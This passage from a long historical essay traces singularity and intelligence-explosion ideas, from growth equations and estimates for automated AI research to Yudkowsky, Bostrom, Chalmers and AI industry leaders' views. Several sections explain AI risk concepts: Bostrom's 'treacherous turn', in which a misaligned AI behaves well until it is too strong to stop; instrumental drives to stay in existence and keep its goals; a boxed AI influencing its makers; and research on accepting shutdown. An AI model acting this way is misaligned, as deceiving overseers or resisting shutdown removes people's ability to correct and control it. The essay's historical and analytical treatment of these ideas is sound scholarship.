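In the second case, substituting V = exp(W) into the equation gives exp(−W) dW = dt. Integrating gives exp(−W) = −t, so W = log(−1/t) and V = −1/t, where t is negative and approaches zero. Speed doubles each time the remaining time halves, as in Yudkowsky's series.

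Moravec considered the third case the most realistic. Its growth looks like an ordinary Moore's law until quite late. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, computers contribute 1% as much as people about 13 years before the curve reaches infinity, 10% about 7 years before, and as much as people only 2 years before.

Moravec thought V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching through more knowledge may take more computing. He tried weaker assumptions, such as V = exp(√W), and still got an infinity. The infinity disappeared only when he reduced the relation to V = W, which gives exponential growth.

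Moravec was surprised to find that the singularity returned when total computing power (V) grew as the square of knowledge (W), or V = W². This would happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. With people still contributing, dW/dt = 1 + W², and the solution, W = tan t, starts at zero and becomes infinite at t = π/2 (about 1.57). Moravec found the cases between V = W and V = W² too hard to solve and left them open.

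### Exponential growth and infinity

The constant contribution from people soon becomes negligible, and dropping it gives a simpler equation, dW/dt = W^p, which covers the cases that Moravec left open. With W = 1 at t = 0, the solution for any p other than 1 is W = [1 − (p − 1)t]^(−1/(p − 1)).

If p is greater than 1, the expression in square brackets reaches zero at t = 1/(p − 1), and W becomes infinite. If p = 1, the solution is W = exp(t), which is always finite. If p is below 1, W grows even more slowly. Among powers of W, the threshold is therefore exactly p = 1. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reached the same result and found that as p approaches 1, the infinity "never actually goes away" but moves further into the future.

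This equation can also express Hanson's objection. If each doubling takes k times as much work as the last, then p = 2 − log₂ k. Yudkowsky's k = 1 gives p = 2, k = 1.5 gives about 1.4, and k = 2 gives 1.

Reaching infinity is less important than it sounds, as the time needed for a millionfold increase in W shows:

| p | Time for W to grow a millionfold | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,998 | Never |
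| 0.99 | 14.8 | Never |
| 1 | 13.8 | Never |
| 1.01 | 12.9 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1 |

People living through growth with p = 0.99 could hardly tell it from growth with p = 1.01, although only the second reaches infinity. The practical questions are how far p is from 1 and whether it stays at that value as knowledge grows.

Some formulas grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity in finite time. Moravec found that if dW/dt = W(1 + log W), then W grows as exp(exp(t) − 1). Kurzweil preferred growth of roughly this kind. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes him as arguing that a network of n people is worth about n log n, because each member gains only a little from every doubling in size. Kurzweil doubted that anyone could justify a power greater than 1.

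Sandberg uses the example of gravity to point out that an equation can be useful even if it contains an infinity. But growth that has fitted a curve in the past may not follow it all the way to infinity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reports that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve with p = 2 to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Sandberg, the population stopped following the curve after 1970.

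### Hanson's two modes of growth

Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Moravec modelled research. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what it would take for the whole economy to grow explosively. His model has a supply of savings and a demand for them from investment projects. With standard assumptions about how people feel about risk, it works as follows:

1. Investors demand a return equal to their discount rate d plus the growth of consumption per person, g. The discount rate measures how much they prefer goods now to goods later, and Hanson set it at 3% a year.
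2. An investor receives only a fraction i of what a project produces, because others can, for example, copy a new invention. If the total return is A, the investor's return is iA.
3. The economy grows at rate g + n, where n is population growth. This equals sA, where s is the fraction of capital that people use to make more capital.

Combining these statements gives g + n = (d − n) × u/(1 − u), where u = s/i. In 1995 population grew by 1.4% a year and u was 68%, so the economy grew by 3.4%. If nothing else changed, the economy would grow by about 14% a year at u = 90% and 158% at u = 99%.

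The formula produces two modes of growth. In the slow mode, better technology mostly leads people to save more, and returns stay close to what impatient investors demand. In the fast mode, u is close to 100% and savings can hardly rise, so better technology mainly raises returns and speeds up growth.

Hanson estimated that u had been 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. At that pace it would reach 100% in about 2150, so he suggested that explosive growth might be a century and a half away. This is a weak forecast. Bostrom pointed out that it depended on only three good data points, since Hanson himself called his figure for 1750 very crude. Hanson did not dispute that the extrapolation was "especially problematic". He had also calculated u from past growth rates, so extending it in a straight line to 100% partly assumes the explosive growth it is meant to predict.

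His explanation of why one invention would probably not be enough is more useful. Investors race to start each project as soon as it looks barely worthwhile, which uses up most of the extra profit from the best ideas. To raise the market return, a technology has to improve the worst project that anyone still funds, so it must improve almost every kind of capital. Even generating electricity for free would make little difference at first, because most of the price of electricity pays for transporting it. Later that year, More raised similar doubts.

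Bostrom answered that superintelligence combined with nanotechnology would have a wide enough range of uses. Hanson agreed about the range but doubted that early breakthroughs would lead quickly to advanced ones. Both points are reasonable, since a machine that can do any job is the best candidate for improving almost every kind of capital, and factories and power stations would still take time to build.

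Hanson soon made better use of the historical record in a paper he began in September 1998, which treated economic history as a sequence of exponential modes. Sandberg gives their doubling times as 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. Another jump of the same size would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000), he said he was basically predicting a "singularity" within the next century. His model never reaches infinity, but two past jumps are very little evidence for the size or date of a third.

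### The same threshold in models of automated AI research

By 2025 economists and AI researchers were using similar equations to ask what would happen if AI took over AI research. The usual starting point, which *The Singularity Has a Distribution* also uses, is dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ, where A is software quality and E is the amount of research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers help, given that some duplicate each other's work.

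If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, E grows in proportion to A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which credits Solomonoff and Moravec with earlier versions, shows that the equation then becomes dA/dt proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). This has the same form as dW/dt = W^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. A reaches infinity if λ is greater than β or, in the usual notation, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

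These modellers have some data, which the writers of the 1990s lacked. They estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency grows by 60% a year while effort grows by 50%, r is about 1.2. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation, uses a value of about 1.25, based on fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that returns to research effort may be high enough for explosive growth in software, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

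*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. To keep the doubling time of software efficiency constant, research effort must grow about 1.8-fold with each doubling if r is 1.2, and about 1.4-fold if r is 1.9. Both growth factors are below the threshold of 2 in Yudkowsky's series. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

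The main doubt is whether more AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computers for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if researchers are a poor substitute for computers, software progress explodes only if it could also have exploded with a constant number of human researchers. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed because nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems to remain useful.

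Another problem with E is that it treats enough weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this would let enough first-year students outperform a leading AI scientist. Vinge's fast-thinking dog raises the same difficulty. The paper therefore separately models the range of tasks AI can do and how efficiently it does them.

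*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that infinite growth requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero. Large training runs can take three months or more. If each round has a minimum length, progress may speed up greatly and then settle into faster exponential growth, much as in Hanson's sequence of growth modes.

Better estimates of r would require figures on how AI companies divide their research spending among staff, computers for experiments and computers that run AI researchers. Most such information exists only inside the companies, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report it.

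## From singularity writing to research on AI risk, 2000 to 2015

Yudkowsky argued with Hanson about explosive growth partly because he hoped to start it himself. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians' list where this ambition came from. He had borrowed Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library and read Vinge's prediction on page 47 that "the world will pass beyond our understanding". He first thought that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

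This is unusually good evidence of influence, because he named the book, the page and the sentence only about two years after reading them. The sentence comes from the note where Vinge explains why he never wrote the sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", not from the novella *True Names* in the same collection.

### An institute to hasten the singularity

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed a nonprofit institute to help create a seed AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky chose these dates because he expected nanotechnology to give people the means to destroy humanity, and he wanted a superhuman mind to exist first to prevent this. He did not think the dates were the most likely ones.

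Volunteers would develop the basic design as open-source software. Companies would then pay for better versions because the program could help their programmers find mistakes. The institute would fund the last stage and run the finished program on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky also wanted supporters to oppose or evade any regulation of AI, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

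His main safety measure was therefore speed, which made sense only if nanotechnology was close and superintelligence was safe. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a critical review of his record, quotes his 1999 claim that 100K of information from the future would be enough to give the world nanotechnology "overnight".

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he knew from the Extropians' list. Atkins provided the first funding. They soon replaced the open-source plan with one for a private research team.

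### The argument that superintelligence must be good

In 2008, Yudkowsky described his early reasoning in a series of essays. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls believing that superintelligence would necessarily bring "supermorality", because his own ethics seemed to come from his intelligence. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* explains how, in 1997, he dismissed the possibility that life has no meaning. If it has none, he reasoned, every outcome is equally good, so the possibility cannot affect any decision, and people should act as if life has a meaning that a superintelligence could find. On this view, anyone who objected that the machine would kill everyone was saying either that this would be right or that nothing is right, and the second claim gave no reason to act differently.

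Yudkowsky came to see that he had confused what is right with what would persuade any possible mind. The argument leaves out the possibility that no goal would persuade every mind but people still care about particular things, such as staying alive.

Bostrom had already made a similar objection on the Extropians' list in December 1998. He thought a superintelligence might recognise what is good but not want to do it, so its makers should give it strong moral drives and a high regard for human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined a machine with too rigid a definition keeping people alive and bored for ever and forbidding them to become uploads. He gave such built-in goals a 1% chance of producing a paradise if the alternative was extermination.

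### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*. It occurred to him that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless, and that they would have a reason to support a rival project. Atkins was probably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for something Atkins would regret. So he began to work out how to give a machine a fallback morality.

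This led to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long work on how to design an AI with benevolent goals, which he called "Friendly AI". He still regarded Friendly AI as insurance against an unlikely case, and the Institute still planned to start programming as soon as it had enough money.

The larger change came in 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky says with some embarrassment that a science-fiction story he was trying to write prompted it. In the story, a physical effect forced a particular outcome, and therefore also the events leading up to it. The effect had no mind, but it steered the future as a mind does, and natural selection did something similar. From these two examples and human intelligence, he arrived at the general idea of an optimisation process, which pushes the future into a narrow range of possibilities that need not include anything people value.

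He then reconsidered his old design, whose only starting goal was to become able to discover the right goal. He concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into all-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run". Such a machine would always seek more resources without ever finding a final goal to use them for.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates this conclusion to late 2002. He decided to stop planning to write code and to admit that he did not know how to build such a machine safely. He had previously compared his project with its rivals, but being the most careful team would not help if every team was going to fail.

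He wrote this account from memory six years later, and he was eager to criticise his younger self. He admits he was unsure of the order of events, and one reader remembered the change as coming about a year earlier. But his emails from 1998 confirm what he used to believe. The theoretical step is also sound as far as it goes, since it removes the reason for thinking a superintelligence would automatically be good. It does not show how often people who try to build a good one would fail.

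### Bill Joy takes the idea to the public

In April 2000, three months before Yudkowsky and Atkins founded the Institute, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. General readers therefore met the idea through someone who built computers and was frightened by it.

Joy acknowledged his sources. He talked with Kurzweil and Searle in a hotel bar at a 1998 conference, and Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication. Joy then read Moravec's *Robot*, and he already knew Drexler's work. He accepted their view of hardware and expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is about 20 doublings, or one every 18 months.

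Joy worried about robots, genetically engineered organisms and nanotechnology together because all three could copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large plants, but he thought small groups might one day cause similar destruction with knowledge alone. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous research. Treaties and inspections would enforce it, and scientists would take an oath like the one doctors take.

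Joy pointed to the agreements against biological weapons as a precedent. But his proposal faces the same difficulty as the bans Vinge had discussed, and his own account makes it worse, because inspectors have little to look for if people need only knowledge to use the dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky was still repeating the usual arguments against relinquishment in 2001. After he changed his mind, he still thought most of them were right about what governments would do badly, but he was no longer confident that private researchers would do better.

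### The companies in Accelerando

Vinge's singularity was "much addressed in subsequent sf", according to the SF Encyclopedia entry *Vinge, Vernor*. One of the best-known examples is *Accelerando* (2005), by the British writer Charles Stross. He assembled it from nine stories, published between 2001 and 2004, that follow several generations of one family through the singularity.

Stross has said that he read the Extropians' list in the 1990s, and the book uses many of the subjects popular on it, including uploads, nanotechnology and private law. In the first story, researchers have copied the nervous systems of lobsters one neuron at a time. The copies escape onto the internet and ask the hero, Manfred Macx, for help. He finds them work running an automated factory in space. He also argues for their rights, because a court that treats an uploaded lobster as property may later treat an uploaded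 person the same way.

Macx makes his living by giving ideas away to people who then do him favours. To keep property from his opponents, he writes software that sets up companies, which own and direct one another and pass assets around faster than human lawyers can follow. His daughter Amber later escapes her mother by selling herself into slavery to a company controlled by her own trust fund. A program in "Valentina" similarly protects herself by forming a corporation, but the resemblance alone does not show that Stross borrowed the idea.

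By the end of the century, the descendants of such companies and of uploaded people have taken apart the inner planets to build computers. They trade in a system called Economics 2.0, which ordinary people cannot understand or take part in. The surviving humans become refugees. Moravec had also predicted that companies in space without human staff would grow far beyond people, but he expected the Earth to remain a protected reserve.

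Stross later complained that readers mistook his novel *Accelerando* for a cheerful one, although most of humanity dies in it. The novel shows how people could lose control of the world even if no machine ever rebels. Each company only does what companies already do, and Macx wins his legal battles with the same kind of software that eventually leaves no place for his family.

### The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

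*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed an argument from the 1990s. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. They had first argued about whether growth would explode. By 2008 Hanson had his own forecast of a sudden jump in growth, so they argued mostly about whether one machine or small team could capture the gains.

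Hanson asked his readers to imagine investing in UberTool, a company with a set of tools that can be used to improve one another. The company plans to keep improving them privately until it can enter and dominate most industries. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long lead in one of the century's most important technologies, yet it did not come to dominate any industry, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

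Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. Engelbart's software helped his engineers work but did not redesign their brains.

The example is strong evidence against expecting a takeover from better tools alone. It is weaker evidence about a machine that can improve its own thinking, because no such machine existed in 1968. But Yudkowsky still had to explain why a better mind would depend on a few large discoveries, which one team could make first, rather than on thousands of small ones. This was their main disagreement, and neither had a decisive experiment.

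Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far a winner can get ahead. A lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning one round helps with the next. It shrinks if competitors can learn each other's methods, share standards or need each other's products. He thought information had leaked more easily with farming and industry than with earlier changes, and he saw this as a good sign. His list resembles Sandberg's 1998 conditions for a dominant technology but is more useful for comparing real industries.

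Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky's argument now required less speed than he had expected in 1998. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he calculated that a processor core running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^17 in two years. He wrote that his argument would still hold if the AI's rise to power took two years, since that would still be too fast for the rest of the world to catch up.

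The stakes were also higher than in the earlier debate, because Yudkowsky now thought that a machine with the wrong goals would leave no chance to correct the mistake. In 1998 he had expected the winning machine to be moral, so he thought it hardly mattered who built it. Hanson at first used "unfriendly" for any competitor that dominated the others. Yudkowsky objected that a mind could be more powerful than all its rivals and still be friendly if it valued people's welfare.

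Five years later, Yudkowsky complained in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents producing still smarter ones. Solomonoff and Moravec had written equations for computing power and knowledge, but these do not describe a mind that becomes qualitatively better.

### Chalmers brings the argument to philosophers

Few academic philosophers had written about Good's argument before Chalmers. He had heard of the singularity by 1997, but wrote that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York prompted him to study it further. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute organised that conference, so Chalmers's account links the institute to the article he published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010.

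Chalmers called a machine at least as intelligent as a person AI, one more intelligent than any person AI+, and a superintelligence AI++. He then argued:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Each premise comes with the condition that no disaster, decision to stop, or other obstacle prevents it. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades or less for each of the others.

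The second premise requires an extendible method, one that people can keep improving until it produces something more intelligent. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but is not extendible, and copying a brain might not be either. The third premise relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good had taken this for granted. Chalmers stated it separately, which gave critics a specific claim to dispute, but he could not show that it was true.

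He also considered confining an AI by developing it inside a simulated world and letting no information in, so that it would not learn about its makers. If no information could get out either, the system would be safe but useless, because people could learn nothing from it. If they did let information out, a clever enough machine might use that channel to influence them.

In 2012 the journal published 26 replies from philosophers, scientists and earlier writers on the subject. The replies gave the argument academic standing but did not settle whether its premises were true.

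### From park benches to paperclips

In 1998, Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that turns the universe into park benches made little impression. In a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, he described one whose main goal is to make paperclips, so it converts the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky soon used the same example, and it is unclear which of them thought of paperclips first. The two later wrote a chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, about the safety and moral status of AIs.

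In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom showed how ordinary instructions might lead to a machine like the bench-maker, even if nobody wanted to build one. Suppose a factory tells its AI to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes them, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. If it has no other goal, even a tiny chance of a mistake justifies another check, so it keeps building better instruments and computers to recount them. Allowing any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 does not remove the problem.

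He also considered an AI that has to make people happy and does it by putting electrodes in their brains. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he wrote, but it would still follow its goal. *varieties of doom*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that AIs will probably understand what people mean before they become superintelligent. People might then use that understanding to shape the AI's goals while they can still correct it. The two claims are compatible, since an AI that understands an instruction early may still not want to obey it.

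### What Superintelligence kept, renamed and dropped

Bostrom quoted Good's argument and acknowledged help from Yudkowsky, Hanson and many others. He avoided the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had acquired "almost millenarian" connotations. The Singularity Institute had already dropped the word from its name in 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

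| Idea from before 2000 | Its place in *Superintelligence* |
|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion | Kept under the same name |
| Vinge's routes to superhuman minds | Kept, with brain emulation added as a separate route |
| Weak and strong superhumanity | Close to "speed" and "quality" superintelligence, beside a "collective" kind made of many lesser minds |
| Hard and soft takeoff | Fast and slow takeoff, with a moderate one between them |
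| Hanson's upload economy | Kept as a main example of a world with many competing minds |
| An opaque wall across the future | Dropped |
| Yudkowsky's belief that superintelligence would be moral | Rejected |

Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff, meaning the rate at which intelligence rises, as the effort spent on improving the system divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. If the machine does most of the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance instead halves each time intelligence doubles, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time, as in Moravec's equations. Bostrom was restating the old dispute about whether improvements get harder, and nobody had measured recalcitrance either.

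Vinge had described a wall beyond which the future could not be predicted, but Bostrom made two claims about a superintelligence's goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. Together, the claims suggest that a machine could harm people without hating them. But the orthogonality thesis implies only that a mind with bad goals is possible, and how likely such a mind is depends on how people build and train it.

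Bostrom also argued that testing might fail. A machine with the wrong goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, then pursue those goals once it is too strong to stop. He called this change the "treacherous turn". The argument raises a serious problem for any test that looks only at behaviour, although it assumes that the machine can plan ahead and hide its intentions before people notice either ability.

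Some sympathetic readers doubted the whole approach. One was Karnofsky of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) proposed building "tool" AIs that suggest answers and leave people to act on them, as a map program suggests a route. Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, agreed with many of his complaints, especially about how the Institute had been run. Bostrom also considered tool AIs, and warned that a program searching widely for a good plan might find one whose dangers its users fail to notice.

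By 2015 the Institute's researchers were working on narrower technical problems. In *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and three colleagues, including Yudkowsky, asked how to make a machine accept being switched off. One proposal adjusts the machine's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses a shutdown button. The machine then has no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to include one in any new machine it builds. They found no proposal that met all their requirements.

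## The early literature in the AI industry and its critics, 2016 to 2026

By 2016 several companies were trying to build the kind of machine Vinge, Moravec and Yudkowsky had written about, and some of their founders had read books on the subject. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he formed his forecast of human-level AI in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Also in 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in human-level AI and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky traced his own career to a page of Vinge's, so Altman's remark indirectly links Vinge to OpenAI. Altman was probably also teasing, since Yudkowsky by then expected such companies to cause a catastrophe.

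### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* on his blog in June 2025. He wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started", but acknowledged that robots did not yet walk the streets and people still died of disease. Early writers on the singularity used the same terms, but Altman named no author or book, so it is unclear from the essay where he found them.

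He described several self-reinforcing processes. AI helps researchers improve AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because people still direct the work. Income from AI pays for more computers. Robots might eventually mine the materials for more robots and run the factories that make their chips. Once the construction of data centres is largely automated, he expected intelligence to cost little more than its electricity.

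Vinge had predicted that the human era would end, whereas Altman expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes while "wonders become routine". He argued that exponential progress always looks vertical to someone looking forward and flat to someone looking back. He is right about the mathematics, since an ability that doubles every year will gain 1,024 times as much in the next ten years as it did in the last ten. But that ratio is the same at every point on the curve, so a steady exponential has no horizon to pass.

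The essay also gives a reason to doubt that progress will stay steady. Altman considered what would happen if AI did a decade of research in a month, which is 120 times the old pace. He argued that people would adapt because they found new jobs after the industrial revolution, but that change took generations. That precedent suggests that people could live with a soft takeoff, but it does not make one more likely.

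Critics attacked Altman's essay from opposite sides. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complained that his statements often read like "a teenager's first sci-fi novel" and took his thesis to be that AI is all upside. This is a little unfair, because he wrote that people must solve the alignment problem, which is getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people want, before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, took the prospect of superintelligence seriously and objected to the word "gentle". He thought Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be.

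In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines the word as the point at which AI can improve itself. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" in an episode of another podcast, released on 6 December. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and nobody can check either one, because there is no agreed threshold for the singularity.

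Altman was also much less relaxed in his December interview than in his essay. He wanted governments to limit how far AI could surpass people in intelligence, so that people could still understand the future and predict it well. He said he was not very confident that fully recursive self-improvement would go well for people. Vinge had described the same loss of understanding as an opaque wall across the future, though he expected competition to defeat any ban. Altman thought the limit could be temporary because people would become more intelligent too. That would require people to improve at least as fast as the machines, which he had just argued might improve very fast.

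### Amodei and *The Player of Games*

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described how AI might improve the world if everything went well. He wanted to avoid what he called "sci-fi" baggage, and gave mind uploads, space exploration and a cyberpunk mood as examples. He argued that a sci-fi tone brings in unstated assumptions about which future is desirable and makes the result read like a fantasy for a narrow subculture, though he did not deny that such things were possible.

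Amodei imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Even at 10 times human speed, a million copies would do ten million years of human work each year. But he rejected "the Singularity", by which he meant a world transformed within seconds or days, because progress requires more than intelligence. Cells grow at a fixed speed, physicists lack data from larger particle accelerators, chaotic systems cannot be predicted far ahead, and clinical trials must follow the law.

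Max More had raised similar objections in 1998, when he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". Amodei does not mention him, so the similarity is not evidence of influence. Accepting the objections also does not imply that change will be slow. Even after allowing for all these delays, Amodei thought AI might defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years.

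Near the end of the essay, Amodei discussed Banks's *The Player of Games*, admitting in a footnote that this broke his own rule about science fiction. The novel's game decides who rules the empire, and a player's strategy tends to express his political outlook. Amodei therefore read Gurgeh's defeat of the emperor as a victory for the Culture's values, which he called "a winning strategy" even though the people who invented the game believe in ruthless competition. He thought ordinary intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy add up over time and lead towards democracy and the rule of law.

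The novel only partly supports this reading. Gurgeh does win by playing as the Culture lives, but his own side used blackmail and secrecy to get him to the game. When the emperor sees that he is losing and tries to shoot Gurgeh, a drone reflects the beam and kills the emperor. The Culture is also vastly more powerful than the empire, so its values are never tested against an equal opponent. More fundamentally, Banks decided who would win, so although the novel can make an idea about cooperation vivid, the outcome of its invented game is not evidence for that idea.

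The Culture is also an odd model for the rule of law, since it has no laws and its votes bind the Minds only while the Minds agree. Amodei hoped AI would strengthen existing democracies, for example by helping people claim public services they are entitled to, but he wrote that he was much less confident about this than about medicine.

Amodei was closer to Banks on what people would do with their time. He saw no reason why a task should lose its meaning because an AI could do it better, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not mind much. Banks had given the same answer about artists in the Culture. Amodei found the economic problem harder. He expected people to stay employed for a while through comparative advantage, the principle that even a less productive worker can gain by specialising, but not once AI became cheap and good at everything.

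One of Amodei's suggestions for that stage was a capitalist economy of AI systems that distribute resources to people. The AI systems would judge what to reward in people, using values ultimately derived from human ones. This would give people less control than Moravec's scheme, in which robot companies would have supported people through taxes set by human voters. Amodei offered the idea only as one possibility that would need a great deal of testing.

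Like Amodei, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, admires Banks. Boucher and McAvan quote him as calling the Culture novels "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. Commentators often connect Altman with the Culture too, but Boucher and McAvan cite no statement by Altman to support this.

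### Musk and the end of money

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has credited Banks more often than any other industry leader has. In 2018 he called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". SpaceX lands its rockets on floating platforms named after ships in *The Player of Games*, and Musk's family office is called Excession, after another Culture novel.

In November 2025, Musk told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. He compared it to growing vegetables, which some people do for pleasure although shops sell them (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*). He also expected money to stop mattering. On a podcast, he described money as a "database for labor allocation", which he said nobody would need once AI and robots could satisfy everyone (Fortune, 2025). Gizmodo quotes him recommending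 Banks's books to anyone who wants a sense of "a probable positive AI future".

In July 2026, Musk told *The Economist* that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years. Ferguson (2026), in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, says Musk acknowledged in the interview that his ideas about the effects of AI came from Banks. According to the description of the interview reproduced in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk also expected people to lose control within ten years.

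Musk describes the Culture accurately on money and control. Banks told The Courier that "having money is a sign of poverty there", and the Minds are in charge. But nobody in the Culture owns the machines that make everything, whereas Musk wants robots to provide 80% of Tesla's value. When Roberts asked Banks about critics who saw the Culture as an American libertarian ideal, Banks said he pretty much despised that philosophy and asked how they had missed the absence of private property. He described the Culture as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons".

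Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025) is one of several articles that accuse Musk of misreading Banks's Culture novels. His reading has some basis. *The Endless Lives of Iain M. Banks* (2013) argues that Banks founded the Culture on libertarian ideals, whatever he thought of libertarians, since it has no government, laws or money. Musk has also noticed the socialism in the novels. Language Log's *The future of AI* summarises a 2024 talk in which he said AI would probably bring "space socialism" in Banks's style.

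The technology doesn't guarantee this. If a few companies own the robots, other people need some claim on what the robots make. Musk has suggested a "universal high income" without saying how it would work. The economist Samuel Solomon told Rogelberg that the political structure would matter as much as the machines, and another economist, Ioana Marinescu, pointed out that robots remain expensive even though AI is getting cheaper. Musk's definition of money also leaves out its use in deciding who gets things that remain scarce. Even if robots can build any number of houses, only a few can stand beside a particular lake.

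Banks did not call the Culture probable either. He told Roberts that it was a place people might reach after dealing with all their stupidities, and added "Maybe." He wondered whether humans were too aggressive to get there without removing any genes that encourage hatred of outsiders. Ferguson objects that the novels assume AI produces limitless abundance and shares people's priorities, both of which he finds unlikely. Banks needed those assumptions to write about life in a utopia. They are a problem only when a reader uses the novels as evidence for a forecast, because whatever a novelist assumes at the start is true in the story.

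### The charge that fiction has become a plan

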